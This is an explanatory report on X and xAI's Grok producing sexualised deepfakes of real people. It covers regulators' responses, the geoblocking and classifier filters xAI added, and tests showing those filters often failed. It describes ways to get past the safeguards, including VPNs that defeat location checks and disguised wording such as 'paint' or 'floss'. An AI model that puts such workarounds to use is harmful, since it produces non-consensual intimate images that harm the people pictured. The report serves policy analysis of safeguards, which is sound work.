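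The European Commission began formal proceedings against X on 26 January. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes the central question as whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December, when the EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

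Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, finding in June 2026 that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. They had no valid consent from the people shown, and no reasonable person would consider such use of their pictures appropriate. He recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could prove that its safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with his findings and kept the tool running, but agreed to yearly outside audits and quarterly reports. He left the complaint unresolved.

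Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws.

### What X and xAI changed

The companies made their first changes 11 days after they say they began investigating. The table combines what they told the Canadian commissioner with X's public statement of 14 January.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | No sexualised deepfakes (realistic fakes) of identifiable people | @Grok |
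| 8 January | Images for paying subscribers only | @Grok |
| 14 January | No sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | Extended to Grok on X and standalone Grok |
| 14 January | No generated images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | @Grok and Grok on X, only where such images are illegal |
| By June | No images or videos for free users in the "Imagine" tab; limits on free users elsewhere | Standalone Grok |
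| By June | Better detection of requests to remove clothing, and of pictures of minors | xAI's filters |

TechSpot reported that the subscription rule blocked free users only when they asked @Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images through X's website, its app and standalone Grok.

In its statement of 14 January, X made two promises, which some news reports merged. It said the @Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. It also said, as DW quotes, that X would "geoblock" the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also distinguishes the limit that applies in every jurisdiction from the one that depends on local law.

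The second promise makes Grok an unusually clear example of an output duty. X did not need to change what the model had learned, and it kept the images available where it thought the law allowed them. It blocked them in the United Kingdom, among other places. British law already prohibited sharing fake intimate images, but creating one became an offence only in February.

The words "where it's illegal" also leave the company to decide what each country's law means. That is fairly easy where a statute bans a specific kind of image, but harder in California, where the attorney general told xAI that its practices broke several general civil laws.

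### How blocking by location works

A service that blocks by location has to estimate where a user is. It usually looks up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database that matches addresses to countries. It can also check the country of the user's account, phone number or payment card.

A classifier then labels the request. For Grok's rule, it would have to recognise that the picture shows a real person and that the user wants revealing clothing. A short list of rules combines the label with the country, so a request labelled "real person, underwear" might be refused in Britain but produce an image in another country. A second classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filters both requests and outputs, including with classifiers that look for words such as "child".

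Blocking by country doesn't require retraining, because the model doesn't use the user's location. When another country bans the images, an engineer adds that country to the list, and can remove it the same day if a court strikes down the ban. Refusal training would change the model for users everywhere. A developer could instead include the user's country in each request and train the model to follow that country's rules, but the model might apply them inconsistently.

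The Chinese chatbot services described earlier left their filters on for users abroad, though they could presumably have switched them off. Whether refusals vary by country therefore depends on the company's choice as well as the law.

A filter that blocks prohibited requests by country can fail by misjudging the user's location or by not recognising that the request is prohibited. Suppose British users send 1,000 prohibited requests, 100 of them through a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. Suppose also that the classifier recognises 90% of prohibited requests. The filter blocks 810 of the 900 requests that appear British. The other 190 get through, 100 because of the wrong location and 90 because the classifier misses them, and a better location database would not stop those 90.

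A more basic problem is that the filter checks the location of the person making the request, not that of the person pictured. A man in a country without a relevant law could still use Grok to undress a woman in Manchester in a photograph and post the result on X. X would also have to hide that post from British users to comply with British law, and its circulation abroad might still harm her. Blocking by location therefore works better for laws about what people in a country may see than for laws meant to protect the people pictured.

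### Did the blocks hold?

On 15 January, the day after X's statement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button. Staff at *The Verge*, a technology news site, could still undress people in photographs and put Musk in a bikini. CBS News reported on 26 January that Grok still let users undress people without consent.

These tests are good evidence that the general limits failed, which xAI said it had extended to Grok on X and standalone Grok on 14 January. They are weaker evidence about the geoblock, because it should not affect a tester in a place where the images are legal. The Washington Times also noted that X's statement had not mentioned standalone Grok.

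In a larger test by Reuters, Grok produced sexualised images of real people in 45 of 55 attempts, according to The Criterion AI, a blog. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, but even the low end would mean the filters usually failed. The overall rate cannot show whether they worked better in countries where X had promised a block.

The only direct comparison between places offers little evidence. *Grok Will No Longer Generate Bikini Images of Real People*, from the phone-comparison site Smartprix, reports that Grok refused requests in Britain and parts of Europe that it still granted in many other regions, and that users could easily get around the block. A convincing test would use photographs of consenting adults and repeat the same requests many times from several countries on the same day. Ofcom came close in February and March, when it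 audited X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, but it tested only for Britain. Its October update contains no results from the audit.

X reported in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that nobody could tell what number had been halved. AI Forensics found a steeper fall in the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing, from over half to close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came too early for the geoblock to explain it, so the measures of 8 January or fading interest in the trend probably contributed more to it.

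### Election questions and Gemini

Google has also restricted its Gemini chatbot by country. In March 2024, before India's general election, it said it had begun to limit which election questions Gemini would answer there, and it applied similar limits in other countries that voted that year. Google described this as a precaution, not as compliance with a ban. Like the Grok case, it shows that a Western developer can withhold answers by country when it wants to, but refusing to discuss an election costs the company much less than refusing to generate images that users are paying for.

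By contrast, when the Oversight Board tested American models from Australia, their refusals varied with the country a request was about, while the user's location stayed the same.

### Inadequate testing or weak safeguards

One explanation for Grok's failure is that American law prevented xAI from testing it properly. The law does obstruct testing that involves images of children, and Pfefferkorn's proposed safe harbor is meant to solve this problem.

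But the law can explain only a small part of what happened, since nearly all the people in the images were adults. xAI's staff could lawfully have tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves and asking for a bikini, then trying "paint", "floss" and other disguised wording. A filter that reliably blocked requests to undress adults would probably have stopped most such requests about children too. Ordinary photographs of clothed children would be enough to train a classifier to recognise that a photograph shows a child, so that training doesn't require illegal images.

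xAI also had a warning that required no testing. The news site *404 Media* reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public replies on X, seven months before the edit button appeared. And the companies introduced new safeguards within two weeks of the scandal without any change in American law.

The evidence that the companies chose weak safeguards is stronger. In its privacy assessment, xAI considered that someone might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation, but the Commissioner found that it rated even periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. One of the protections it cited was a limit on requests made without logging in. It did not separately assess @Grok, which posts its images publicly, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach the same service. X did not update its own assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March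 2026.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found a similar gap in the risk reports that X must file each year in the EU. None of the three reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". The paper also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

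Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also alleges that the weakness in Grok's safeguards was deliberate. His lawsuit accuses the companies of removing "industry-standard safeguards" and promoting a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX, replied that such images have no place in Grok and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. No court has ruled on the allegation.

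The phrase "industry-standard safeguards" implies that other American developers did better under the same federal law. If so, the law on testing did not prevent xAI from doing better too. The best evidence for this would be a test that gave the same photographs and requests to several companies' image tools. Grok's rivals also had neither a button beside every picture on a social network nor an account that posted the results publicly, so a similar flaw in their filters might have led to far fewer images. xAI chose to add that button before testing the filters on adults, and no law on safety training data required it to do so.
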